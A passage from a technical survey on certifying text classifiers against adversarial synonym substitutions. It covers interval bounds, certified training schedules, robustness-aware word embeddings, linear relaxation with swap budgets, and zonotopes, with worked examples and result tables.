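The interval rows are flat because the intervals don't depend on the budget. A sentence has to pass the same test whether the attacker may replace one word or every word.

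Linear bounds, which express each output as a function of the input words, can account for a limit on the number of swaps. For the ordinary classifier, they verify 65.0% of the sentences at one swap and 38.7% at six. Allowing a second swap lowers the share by 13.8 points, while allowing a sixth lowers it by only 0.5, as one would expect if the most damaging swaps come first and short sentences soon run out of words with synonyms. Xu and colleagues ran no attack on these classifiers, so it is unclear how many of the unverified sentences can actually be misclassified and how many fail only because the bounds are loose. On an ordinarily trained LSTM, the same linear bounds verified no sentences, even for a single swap.

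In the last two rows, counting swaps helped little or not at all on short sentences. The classifier trained for one swap, with bounds that could count it, reached 77.0% at that budget, compared with 76.6% for the one trained against intervals, which cover the replacement of every word. At six swaps the order reversed, with 73.9% against 76.6%. Six swaps are a much smaller share of the words in a long review, so counting swaps could matter more there.

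Abstractive Recursive Certification, a newer interval method for text, also becomes less effective when the attacker may substitute more words, according to Bouri and colleagues.

### Moving the synonyms closer together

If the spread of the synonym vectors loosens the bounds, an embedding that places synonyms closer together should tighten them without changing the word list. Huang and colleagues tested this because their bounds verified few sentences unless they had trained the classifier for verification, and they suspected that the corners of the simplex were too far apart. They replaced the GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones and repeated the word-level experiments.

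The share of sentences that interval bounds could verify rose by up to 33.2 points, with the largest gain for the ordinary classifier at delta = 1. The gains were most marked for budgets of one to three. Accuracy on unmodified sentences fell slightly. Accuracy under attack and under exhaustive search also improved, so part of the gain came from a classifier that was harder to fool. Moving a synonym closer to the original word reduces both the real change in the score and the size of the region, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

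The test also favoured the idea, because the counter-fitted vectors were trained on word pairs from the paraphrase database PPDB and the dictionary WordNet, and Huang and colleagues also took the attacker's synonyms from PPDB. The kind of word pairs the attacker may use were therefore already close together in the embedding. The idea would probably help less with synonyms from an unrelated thesaurus.

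A useful embedding has to reduce the distance between synonyms relative to the distance between words that should lead to different answers. Shrinking the whole embedding would not have the same effect, because if every vector were half as long, training could double the weights of the next layer.

Dong and colleagues also found that accuracy under attack depends on the embedding. They trained word vectors against adversarial points in the hulls, froze them, and then trained an ordinary LSTM on them with no other defence. The LSTM was 73.4% accurate on film reviews under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for the same network on GloVe vectors. Accuracy on unmodified reviews dropped from 88.5% to 84.1%.

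The limiting case gives all linked synonyms the same vector. Dong and colleagues report 71.3% accuracy on film reviews for this approach, with or without an attacker. That is better than one might expect from a method that groups "good" with "terrible", and only about three points below the 74.2% certified accuracy of Jia and colleagues' best interval-trained network.

### Does the volume of the box matter?

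Dong and colleagues argue that the unnecessary space inside boxes can grow with the depth of the network and the dimension of the embedding, so boxes suit shallow networks and leave much of a larger network's capacity unused. They apply this criticism to both 2019 papers, although Huang and colleagues start with a simplex as the input region and use the first box only after the first layer.

A certificate depends on the width of the intervals, and the excess width grows much more slowly with dimension than the excess volume does. With random words, the excess width grows with the square root of the dimension, from a factor of 5.6 in 50 dimensions to 13.8 in 300.

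The same model shows what larger sets do. In 300 dimensions, the real range of a typical feature and its range over the box are, in standard deviations:

| Words in the set | Real range | Range over the box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 15.6 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 2.97 | 41.0 | 38.1 |
| 25 | 3.93 | 54.3 | 50.4 |

The ratio between the two ranges is the same in every row, so in relative terms the box is no worse for 25 words than for two. But the margin has to cover the difference between the ranges, which more than triples. Trained embeddings are not random, and a learned layer before the box can remove much of this difference, but its growth with set size comes from the words themselves.

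The argument about depth has better support. In Dong and colleagues' tests on film reviews, a CNN trained on the hulls kept 78.2% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 75.0% for one trained on boxes with interval bounds. For LSTMs, the figures were 79.0% and 64.7%. Both networks started from 300-dimensional vectors and the same synonym lists, so the volume of the input boxes can hardly explain why the gap was 3 points for the CNN and 14 for the LSTM, but the LSTM's long chain of steps can. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shape, because training on the hulls used a search for adversarial points and gave no certificate, whereas training on the boxes used guaranteed bounds.

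Points that match no word seem to be harmful in themselves. When Dong and colleagues removed the term that steers their search toward single words, allowing it to settle on any blend of synonyms, the CNN's accuracy under the genetic attack fell from 78.2% to 75.1%. Under a second attack, which replaces the most influential words first, it fell from 75.7% to 61.6%. The search stayed inside the hull with or without the term, so even the smallest convex region around the synonyms held enough of these points to make training less effective.

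## Training the classifier to tighten its own bounds

Interval bounds almost never certify an ordinarily trained classifier, whichever region encloses the synonyms. For the film-review CNN of Jia and colleagues, the bounds certified 0.1% of test reviews after ordinary training and 74.2% after training against the bounds. The synonym lists and interval rules were the same both times, so the difference came from the weights.

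### The training objective

Ordinary training reduces the loss on each text as it was written. Certified training adds a second loss that covers every text the attacker can produce. The loss falls as the margin rises, so a lower limit on the margin gives an upper limit on the loss. For each training text, Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − kappa) × normal loss + kappa × upper bound on the worst-case loss.

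Setting kappa to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 trains only on the worst-case loss. Jia and colleagues used 0.8 for film reviews and 0.5 for SNLI, the sentence-pair task.

In the small network from earlier, the score is ReLU(d1 + d2) − ReLU(d1). If the review contains "good", the score is 0.8 and the usual two-class loss, log(1 + exp(−score)), is 0.37. The lower limit on the score is −0.4, which gives a worst-case bound of 0.91 on the loss. The real worst case is "fine", with a score of 0.4 and a loss of 0.51. With kappa = 0.8, training minimises the weighted sum 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.80. The gap between 0.51 and 0.91 comes only from loose bounds, so the optimiser can lower the total by tightening the bounds as well as by making the classifier more robust.

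Huang and colleagues instead multiply the normal loss by kappa, which they lower steadily from 1 to 0.25. In the notation of Jia and colleagues, this raises the weight on the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.75.

Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, calculates how the loss changes with each weight, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. The interval bounds are computed with additions, multiplications, absolute values and comparisons, so backpropagation works through them as it does through the network itself. Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because it would have required a new search for bad substitutions at every training step.

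### Growing the boxes

A network with random weights has very loose bounds, and full-size boxes make the worst-case loss enormous from the first step. Jia and colleagues therefore start with boxes of zero size and let them grow. They multiply the distance from the original word to each side of its box by a factor epsilon:

lower limit = phi(x)_j − epsilon × (phi(x)_j − l_j), upper limit = phi(x)_j + epsilon × (u_j − phi(x)_j).

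The box shrinks toward the original word rather than its own centre. If the review contains "great", at (1.4, 1.2), and the full box is [0.6, 1.4] × [0.4, 1.2], then epsilon = 0.5 gives [1.0, 1.4] × [0.8, 1.2]. "Good" sits on a corner of this smaller box and "fine" lies outside it, so a bound computed at epsilon = 0.5 doesn't guarantee robustness to every allowed substitution. Only the last stage of training, at epsilon = 1, and the final certificates cover the whole substitution set.

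Jia and colleagues increased epsilon and kappa linearly over the first 40 passes through the film reviews for the bag-of-words model and the CNN, and over the first 20 for the LSTM. They then continued training at the final values and chose the stopping point by certified accuracy on held-out reviews. They also tested training without the gradual increase. The table gives certified accuracy, in percent, on 1,000 development reviews.

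| | Both grow | epsilon fixed at 1 | kappa fixed at its maximum | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 68.8 | 46.6 | 69.8 | 66.3 |
| CNN | 72.5 | 67.6 | 74.5 | 65.3 |
| LSTM | 62.5 | 43.7 | 63.0 | 62.0 |

Using full boxes from the start while kappa grew lowered accuracy by 22 points for the bag-of-words model, 19 for the LSTM and 5 for the CNN. Holding kappa constant did not lower accuracy and may have raised it slightly, although a one-point gain is only ten reviews.

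Surprisingly, the last column shows that fixing both factors hurt the bag-of-words model and the LSTM much less than fixing epsilon alone. Jia and colleagues don't explain this. When kappa starts small and grows, the network may first learn weights that suit the normal loss but give very loose bounds, and then have trouble recovering. A large kappa from the start would keep it away from such weights.

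### Word vectors that fit in boxes

In their standard set-up, Jia and colleagues used a learned layer to transform each GloVe vector before drawing the box, and trained a CNN to 72.5% certified accuracy on the development reviews. When they removed that layer, or drew the box before it, they could not get above 52.2%.

To see what the layer had learned, they measured the box around each word and its neighbours. They divided the width in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation over the whole vocabulary, then averaged the results. Without the division, a layer that merely shrank every vector would appear to help. After certified training of the CNN, the box was narrower than the corresponding GloVe box for 78.2% of the words that have neighbours, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training. These percentages don't measure how much the boxes shrank or how well each box fits the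 hull inside it.

*Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains the word vectors directly for this purpose. For each word, its loss finds the distance to the furthest synonym in each coordinate and sums these distances. Minimising this sum narrows the box. This term alone would also pull the whole vocabulary together, since chains of synonyms link words of opposite meaning. A second term therefore pushes randomly chosen words away until they are a set distance apart.

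Combining this with interval training raised certified accuracy on film reviews from 76.73% to 84.78%, in half as many passes through the data. On SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences, it rose from 69.15% to 76.95%. The new vectors reached 72.37% on the reviews even with a classifier trained in the ordinary way, for only one pass because further passes lowered certified accuracy. So the vectors alone can achieve most of what interval training does on this task, as long as the layers above them barely move from their starting weights.

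These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2019. Wang and colleagues list 67.83% for the original CNN, whereas Jia and colleagues published 74.2%, and they used a larger network for their own experiments.

### The 2019 results

Jia and colleagues compared certified training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly altered copies of each training text. The table gives the percentage of test texts that each classifier got right under the genetic attack and the percentage that interval bounds certified. The film-review figures cover 1,000 test reviews, and the SNLI figures cover all 9,824 pairs in the test set.

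| | Normal: attack | Normal: certified | Augmented: attack | Augmented: certified | Certified training: attack | Certified training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 | 0.8 | 34.6 | 3.5 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 | 0.1 | 35.2 | 0.3 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 | 0.0 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 | 2.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
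| SNLI, attention | 40.3 | 1.4 | 70.8 | 1.4 | 73.7 | 72.4 |

After certified training, the attack and certified figures are never more than 2.3 points apart. In all five cases, the certified figure for certified training is also higher than the attack figure for augmentation. The certified figure is a lower limit on robustness and the attack figure is an upper limit, so certified training produced the more robust classifier every time, regardless of how strong the attack was.

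The size of that advantage varies widely. It is at least 30 points on film reviews, but may be as small as 1.6 for the attention model on SNLI, where the augmented model kept 70.8% accuracy under attack. Interval bounds certified only 1.4% of the pairs for that augmented model. Loose bounds probably explain most of the gap, because the attacker could change only one short sentence per pair and the genetic attack should cover a good part of the combinations. On SNLI, then, certified training mostly made it possible to prove robustness that augmentation had already largely achieved. Augmentation achieved little on long reviews, presumably because four random copies are a negligible sample of 10^31 combinations.

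Certified training also changed the remaining errors. The attack sometimes needed one swap to fool the normally trained CNN, such as "found" to "discovered", and sometimes 15. Against the certified CNN, it either succeeded after a couple of swaps or failed. Among the reviews on which the attack succeeded against each network, the certified CNN had given the correct class more than 70% probability in 14% of cases, compared with 92% for the normally trained network and 87% for the augmented one.

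### A check against exhaustive search

Huang and colleagues could test every allowed text, so their comparison doesn't depend on how strong an attack is. They allowed up to three changes per film-review sentence and up to two per news article. The table shows accuracy under the HotFlip attack and under exhaustive search.

| Training | Sentences, typing errors: attack | Exhaustive | Sentences, synonyms: attack | Exhaustive | News, typing errors: attack | Exhaustive |
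|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.5 | 10.3 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| Augmented | 37.8 | 13.7 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| Adversarial | 74.9 | 25.8 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| Certified | 73.1 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

Against typing errors in sentences, adversarial training does slightly better than certified training under the attack but 47 points worse under exhaustive search. For synonyms in the same sentences, certified training leads by only 1.9 points. The synonym spaces are small, and training on the worst texts that HotFlip finds covers them nearly as well as certified training does. The benefit of covering the whole space at once grows with its size, which agrees with the contrast between SNLI and the film reviews.

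Certified training lowers accuracy on unmodified texts. Jia and colleagues' CNN fell from 89% to 81% on film reviews, and their bag-of-words model fell from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Huang and colleagues reported losses of 5.6 points for typing errors in sentences, 3.1 for synonyms and 1.9 for news. One pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. The certified CNN got only 86% of its own training reviews right, a smaller share than the normally trained CNN got right on unseen reviews, so overfitting does not explain the loss. Lowering kappa recovers some accuracy but reduces robustness.

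### How training makes the bounds tight

The small example network has loose bounds because d1 reaches the score by two paths of opposite sign. If training halves the weight on the negative path, the score becomes ReLU(d1 + d2) − 0.5 × ReLU(d1). The lower limit then rises from −0.4 to 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is enough to certify the review. Propagation tightness, which is 1 when propagation adds no looseness, rises from 0.33 to 0.6.

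Halving the weight also changes what the network computes. Where both ReLUs are on, the score used to equal d2 and now equals 0.5 × d1 + d2, so a network that needs d2 alone can no longer compute it this way. In general, tight bounds impose a form of regularisation, or restriction on the weights, under which the network has to do without features that it would obtain by subtracting one large quantity from another.

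Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for networks without activations. Under conditions on how quickly the true and computed widths change with the weights, a small step that reduces the extra loss caused by the box never reduces tightness. They also measured the tightness of trained image classifiers. A small convolutional network reached 0.98 when trained against large pixel changes, while adversarial training barely changed tightness.

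Their comparison also includes SABR, a method that combines attacks with small boxes. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) explains that SABR first searches the allowed images for a damaging one, then draws a box around it that is much smaller than the full region and computes the interval loss on that box alone. The result is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the small box leaves out most of the allowed images. Certificates are still valid because a sound verifier computes them after training.

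Mao and colleagues give these results for a four-layer network on the CIFAR-10 images:

| Training | Pixel change | Clean accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2 | 0.001 | not given |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| Intervals | 2/255 | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3 | 0.007 | not given |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
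| Intervals | 8/255 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

For each size of change, tighter networks have lower clean accuracy. For small changes, SABR has higher clean and certified accuracy than interval training with less than a quarter of the tightness, so interval training restricted the weights far more than robustness required. For large changes, the two methods have almost equal certified accuracy.

These certificates came from a much stronger verifier than interval propagation, one that can handle a network with a tightness of 0.18. The 2019 text classifiers had to pass interval propagation itself, which is less able to certify a network with loose bounds.

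### Why looser bounds train better

Training with tighter bounds often gives worse results, even though it should restrict the network less. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained one network for handwritten digits with several kinds of bound, each time certifying it with the kind used in training. Intervals, by far the loosest on an ordinary network, gave 86.8% certified accuracy, while CROWN, the tightest in that comparison, gave 70.2%.

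A third method, hBox, uses intervals only at ReLUs that might be either on or off, and tracks exact linear dependence everywhere else. It provably certifies every input that intervals certify, so the best possible network for hBox is at least as good as the best possible network for intervals, as Jovanović and colleagues state in a theorem. Training with hBox nevertheless gave only 83.7%, which must be because training failed to find the better weights that exist.

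They identify two properties that make the search hard. The first is discontinuity. When a ReLU's input can be negative or positive, CROWN bounds the output from below by 0 if the input's interval extends further below zero, and by the input itself if it extends further above. With an input interval of [−1, 0.999], the lower limit of the output is 0. With [−1, 1.001], it jumps to −1. A tiny change in a weight can thus change the loss abruptly, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect this. The second property is sensitivity, meaning that the loss curves sharply as the weights change, so a step in the direction that looks best may make the loss worse. Interval bounds are continuous and less sensitive. Modifying a tighter bound to improve one property often made another worse.

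*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts this diagnosis and smooths the loss to make its gradients useful again. It also notes that, strangely, the most successful methods start from the loosest bounds and then deliberately make them unsound to restrict the weights less.

All of this evidence comes from experiments on images. Text classifiers have also been trained with linear bounds, but the comparison there involves substitution budgets as well as tightness.

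### What interval proofs can reach in principle

Certified training could fail for a deeper reason, which is that no weights give good enough interval bounds. Two lines of theory seem to lead to opposite conclusions about whether such weights exist.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any desired precision, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that the interval computed for every input box is within that precision of the function's true range. Wang (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extends the result to other activations, but also shows that no efficient procedure can construct such networks in general.

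Mirman and colleagues consider a dataset of three points on a line, with 0 labelled positive and −2 and 2 labelled negative. They prove that no single ReLU network can be verified with interval bounds on every range extending less than 1 from each point. The ranges around neighbouring points can come arbitrarily close but never touch.

A network that meets the demand has a positive score just to the right of −1 and a negative one just to the left, so by continuity its score at −1 is exactly 0. The same holds at 1. By their main theorem, if a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, then some range strictly between them has a computed interval that contains this output. So some range inside (−1, 1) has an interval that contains 0. A slightly larger range centred on 0 still extends less than 1 each way, and its interval also contains 0, so the proof fails there. A network with a single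 hidden layer can be robust on all these ranges, but interval bounds cannot prove it.

The two results are compatible because of the word "every". If the ranges extend 0.99 from each point, a gap of 0.02 remains between neighbours. A continuous function can cross zero inside that gap, so by the theorem of Baader and colleagues there is a network that can be certified with intervals. The impossibility result applies only when the gap may become arbitrarily small.

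Because word boxes have fixed sizes, the impossibility result applies to a finite set of texts only if the boxes of a positive and a negative text touch or overlap, and in that case even an exact verifier would fail on the boxes. Two texts overlap only if their boxes share a point at every position. One word without synonyms usually prevents this, because its box is a single point that would have to fall inside the other text's interval in all 300 coordinates. If the other box holds nine random words, the chance of that is 0.8^300, or about 1 in 10^29. So for almost any collection of labelled reviews, there is a ReLU network that interval bounds can certify on all of them.

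That is limited reassurance, because the network may be enormous, nobody has an efficient way to find it, and it need not be right about new reviews. The network's architecture also matters. Mirman and colleagues show that intervals cannot certify a network with one hidden layer on nine points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, even when the range around each point extends only 0.5 each way. The bag-of-words classifier of Jia and colleagues has one hidden layer above its average, so this limit applies to it along any single coordinate. But reviews whose labels alternate that often along one coordinate would be unusual, and underfitting in practice more likely comes from the optimisation and the strong restriction on the weights.

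### Retuning the old methods

The advantage of newer training methods over older ones depends on how carefully the older ones are tuned. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training on images, reran both under common conditions. On handwritten digits with pixel changes up to 0.1, the certified accuracy of plain interval training rose from a published 97.95% to 98.26%. MTL-IBP, a newer method whose loss is a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on an adversarial example, stayed at about 98.4%, so most of its published advantage disappeared.

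In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues compared each method's whole range of best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, because every method can trade one for the other and a single pair of accuracies can therefore mislead. An automatic search tried 300 settings per method and benchmark. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 8/255, all the methods performed broadly similarly, and plain intervals gave some of the best results where clean accuracy matters most. With changes of 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly ahead. SABR did best on clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP did best on certified accuracy by a small margin.

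Many recent image papers had dropped the gradual shift from normal to worst-case loss, which kappa controls. Kaulen and colleagues found that this shift was among the most influential settings for interval training, and that the best configurations often gave the normal loss more weight for longer. The text ablation by Jia and colleagues pointed the other way. However, it tested only one alternative per network, while Kaulen and colleagues' image search varied kappa together with the length of the schedule and the learning rate.

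Image researchers commonly choose settings by looking at test results. Kaulen and colleagues also found that every trade-off curve got worse when they used a separate validation set instead. Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tuned on held-out development data, so this bias does not affect their figures, but undertuning probably does. Wang and colleagues reached 76.73% with plain interval training on film reviews by choosing a larger network and a better schedule, before adding their new vectors. Kaulen and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for attacks other than small pixel changes, and nobody seems to have run a comparable search for word substitutions.

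### Small boxes and attacks on text

SABR and MTL-IBP do not appear to have been tried on word substitutions either. The closest precedent is A3T, a 2020 method by Zhang and colleagues, which splits the attacker's possible changes into two groups. A search handles changes that intervals cover badly, such as duplicating a word or deleting "the", and returns the few most damaging texts. A3T then draws boxes around each text to cover the remaining changes, such as synonyms, and trains on the largest loss found. As in SABR, this loss is neither a guaranteed upper bound nor the loss from a pure attack. But A3T keeps the synonym boxes at full size, and SABR's gain comes from shrinking its boxes.

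Other recent work on text has moved away from boxes. Dong and colleagues train on adversarial points inside the convex hull, partly because they can search a continuous region with gradients. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) limits how much the network's output can vary with its input, and Bouri and colleagues (2026) extend that idea.

The parts for a text version of SABR already exist. Dong and colleagues' search finds a damaging point in the hull, and Jia and colleagues' factor epsilon shrinks a box. One would only have to centre the small box on the damaging point instead of the original word. Whether this would raise certified accuracy depends on the verifier. Smaller boxes in training leave the network with looser bounds, and on images, a verifier that needs far more computation than interval propagation compensated for this. Kaulen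 and colleagues report 1,585 hours of verification for the SABR networks on one CIFAR-10 benchmark, or 227 with a shorter time limit per image, whereas interval certificates for a whole set of reviews take seconds.

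## Tighter bounds and other uses of the same word sets

On images, a stronger verifier can certify networks whose interval bounds are far too loose. For synonym substitutions, the counterpart is linear relaxation, which bounds each number in the network by linear functions of the word embeddings instead of by two constants. It uses the same substitution sets as interval propagation, but it can take its final minimum over the words themselves, while interval propagation uses only the box around their embeddings.

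### Two lines around each ReLU

Weighted sums are already linear, so only the other operations need bounding. Suppose the input h of a ReLU lies in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the ReLU copies its input, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0, so in both cases it is linear over the whole range. Otherwise the method encloses the ReLU between two lines:

- above, the line through (l, 0) and (u, u),
- below, a line through (0, 0) with any slope from 0 to 1.

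For h in [−0.5, 1.1], the upper line is about 0.69 × (h + 0.5), and a lower line of slope 1 is h. Interval propagation amounts to using two flat lines, at 0 and at 1.1.

To bound a score from below, the method replaces each ReLU with a positive coefficient by its linear lower bound and each ReLU with a negative coefficient by its linear upper bound. These replacements never increase the expression, so the result is a lower bound on the score.

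### Working back to the words

A small variation on the earlier example network has one ReLU that can be on or off. The hidden values are h2 = d1 + d2 − 1.5 and h3 = d1, and the score is ReLU(h2) − ReLU(h3) + 1.2. The review is positive, so the score must stay above zero.

| | good | fine | great | interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | [0.6, 1.4] |
| d2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | [0.4, 1.2] |
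| h2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.1 | [−0.5, 1.1] |
| score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | [−0.2, 1.7] |

All three words give a positive score, but the interval's lower limit is −0.2, so interval propagation does not certify the text.

Linear relaxation starts from the score and works backwards. The second ReLU is always on, so it equals d1. The first has a positive coefficient, so its lower line takes its place. With slope 1, this gives

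score ≥ (d1 + d2 − 1.5) − d1 + 1.2 = d2 − 0.3.

The two occurrences of d1 cancel, which cannot happen in interval arithmetic. The right-hand side is linear in the embedding, so it reaches its minimum over the hull at one of the words. Its value is 0.5 for "good", 0.1 for "fine" and 0.9 for "great", so the score is at least 0.1 and the text is certified.

The bound depends on the slope. With slope 0, it is 1.2 − d1, which is −0.2 at "great", no better than the interval bound. With slope 0.5, it is 0.45 − 0.5 × d1 + 0.5 × d2, which equals 0.35 at all three words. CROWN would choose slope 1 here because u is larger than |l|, while some later methods search for the best slope with an optimiser, which takes more computation.

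The slope of 0.5 also shows why the last step should use the words rather than the box. The linear function's minimum over the box is −0.05, at d1 = 1.4 and d2 = 0.4, so the certificate is lost. Its minimum over the words is 0.35. No method that covers the whole hull can give a higher lower bound, because the network outputs 0.35 at (0.85, 0.65), a blend of "fine" and "good". The lowest score of any real word is 0.5, and the remaining gap comes from covering the hull, so it affects linear relaxation as well as interval bounds.

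In a deeper network, the method repeats the substitution layer by layer and adds up the coefficients wherever several paths lead back to the same number. At the end only the embeddings remain:

score ≥ b + Σ_i a_i · phi(w_i),

where b is a constant and a_i is the list of coefficients for position i. Xu and colleagues wrote software that does this for any network that a computation graph can describe, so that nobody has to derive the bounds by hand for each architecture. They illustrate it on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers. Intervals bound its output by [−56, 32], and backward substitution bounds it by [−42, 24.3], even with a flat lower line at every ReLU that might be on or off.

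The method needs a range [l, u] for every nonlinear operation before it can draw the lines. Running a separate backward pass for each l and u gives the tightest ranges but is too slow for training. A faster version computes the ranges with interval propagation and runs the backward pass only for the output. For a two-class classifier with one score, its computation grows with the size of the network at the same rate as that of interval propagation. Another version carries the linear functions forward from the input, and its computation grows with the number of embedding coordinates that the attacker can change.

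### Counting the swaps

The final linear bound adds up one contribution per position, so a limit on the number of swaps is easy to enforce. Xu and colleagues do this with dynamic programming, which computes the bound one word at a time and reuses stored results.

Let g(i, j) be the lowest value that b plus the contributions of the first i words can take when the attacker has replaced exactly j of them. With no swaps, g(i, 0) is b plus the contributions of the original words. For j of at least 1,

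g(i, j) = min( g(i−1, j) + a_i · phi(w_i), g(i−1, j−1) + min over substitutes w′ of a_i · phi(w′) ).

The first option keeps word i, and the second replaces it, using one swap. If at most delta swaps are allowed, the bound is the smallest of g(L, 0), g(L, 1), …, g(L, delta), where L is the length of the text.

Take the invented text "good film ending", with b = 0.1 and these contributions:

| Position | Original word | Lowest substitute |
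|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.2 (fine) |
| film | 0.1 | −0.1 (movie) |
| ending | 0.0 | −0.3 (finale) |

For delta = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

| After word | No swap | One swap |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.1 | impossible |
| good | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| film | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 | min(0.3 + 0.1, 0.7 − 0.1) = 0.4 |
| ending | 0.8 + 0.0 = 0.8 | min(0.4 + 0.0, 0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4 |

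The score is at least 0.4 if the attacker may replace one word. The worst choice is replacing "good" with "fine", which lowers the bound by 0.4. With two replacements the bound is 0.1, so the text is still certified, but with three it is −0.1, so the text is no longer certified.

Since the positions don't affect one another, one could also find the largest possible drop at each position and subtract the delta largest of these drops, which gives the same answer. Both methods take little computation. A 32-word sentence with a budget of six needs a table of 33 × 7 numbers, after evaluating each substitute once.

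The result is exact for the linear function but not for the network. When intervals supply the ranges [l, u], those ranges allow every word to change at once, so the budget takes effect only at the last step and the bounding lines are farther apart than necessary. The dynamic programme still avoids the main weakness of Huang and colleagues' simplex, which stretches every swap by delta and needs an affine first layer. It works on any network for which linear bounds exist.

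### Results on a small LSTM and a small Transformer

Xu and colleagues tested their bounds on SST-2 with a one-layer Transformer and a one-layer LSTM. The Transformer has four attention heads and represents each word by 64 numbers. The LSTM has a state of 64 numbers in each reading direction. They removed the division by the standard deviation from the Transformer's layer normalisation, a step that rescales each word's numbers, because that division is hard to bound.

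With one word swap allowed, interval bounds verified 0.6% of sentences on the ordinarily trained Transformer and linear bounds verified 65.0%, as in the earlier table. Linear bounds without the backward pass verified 60.6%. All three results are for the same network, so at least 64% of sentences were robust to one swap even though interval bounds did not verify them.

The ordinary LSTM is different. Linear bounds verified none of its sentences, fewer even than the 0.6% that intervals managed. Products may be part of the reason. If x and y have lower limits l_x and l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) is never negative, which gives the linear bound

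xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

For x times x with x in [−1, 2], the linear lower bound is −2x − 1, which falls to −5 at x = 2. The interval rule gives −2, and the true minimum is 0. Taken alone, a linear bound on a product can thus be looser than the interval bound, and it helps only if later terms cancel the slope. The LSTM here multiplies several times per word and reads up to 32 words.

After certified training, most of the difference between the two kinds of bound disappears. These figures are averages over five training runs, in percent:

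| Network | Bounds used in training and testing | Unmodified | One swap | Six swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | intervals | 79.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| LSTM | intervals and linear | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Transformer | intervals | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Transformer | intervals and linear | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

Linear bounds add 0.4 points for the LSTM and 0.8 for the Transformer. The LSTM's gain is well within chance, since its verified accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across runs. The single LSTM run listed under one swap reached 78.2%, while the five runs under six swaps averaged 76.2%. That difference also reflects noise, because interval training ignores the budget and is the same procedure in both cases. The Transformer's gain is small but more credible, because its standard deviations are 0.2 to 0.3.

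The combined method trains with linear bounds only during the first ten passes through the data. Over those passes, the training loss mixes linear and interval bounds, and the weight on the linear bounds falls to zero while the word boxes grow to full size. The last 15 passes use interval bounds alone. The finished network has therefore learned to pass the interval test with every word replaceable, so a verifier that accounts for the number of swaps adds little.

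Linear relaxation is most valuable for networks not trained for interval bounds. On SST-2, interval training lowers accuracy on unmodified sentences from 84.9% to 79.8% for the LSTM and from 82.0% to 78.4% for the Transformer. But it also makes interval bounds, which take less compute than linear relaxation, nearly sufficient for verification.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a region that keeps some of the dependence between coordinates. It writes every number as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. The words good, fine and great fit this description with one variable e:

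d1 = 1.0 + 0.4e, d2 = 0.8 + 0.4e.

Subtracting gives d1 − d2 = 0.2 exactly, whereas the box gave [−0.6, 1.0]. Affine steps add no error. A nonlinear step adds a new variable for the error it introduces, so the description grows through the network. A verifier has to merge variables from time to time to limit the computation.

To handle Transformers, zonotopes need a rule for products. For x in [−1, 2], the zonotope form is x = 0.5 + 1.5e, and squaring it gives 0.25 + 1.5e + 2.25e². The last term lies in [0, 2.25], so x² is at least −1.25, which is below the true minimum of 0 but better than the interval bound of −2. DeepT, a verifier published in 2021, carries zonotopes through the dot products and softmax of a Transformer. It certified small sentiment classifiers when every word could be replaced by any of its listed synonyms. The 2026 work on Chebyshev polynomials mentioned earlier applies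 the same idea to softmax.

Zonotopes fit synonym sets less well than they fit pixel perturbations. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, but the convex hull of three words that don't lie on a line is a triangle, which has no centre of symmetry. An input zonotope that contains the triangle must therefore also include points outside it. A box does too, and usually includes a larger region outside the triangle.

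### Bounding how fast the output can change

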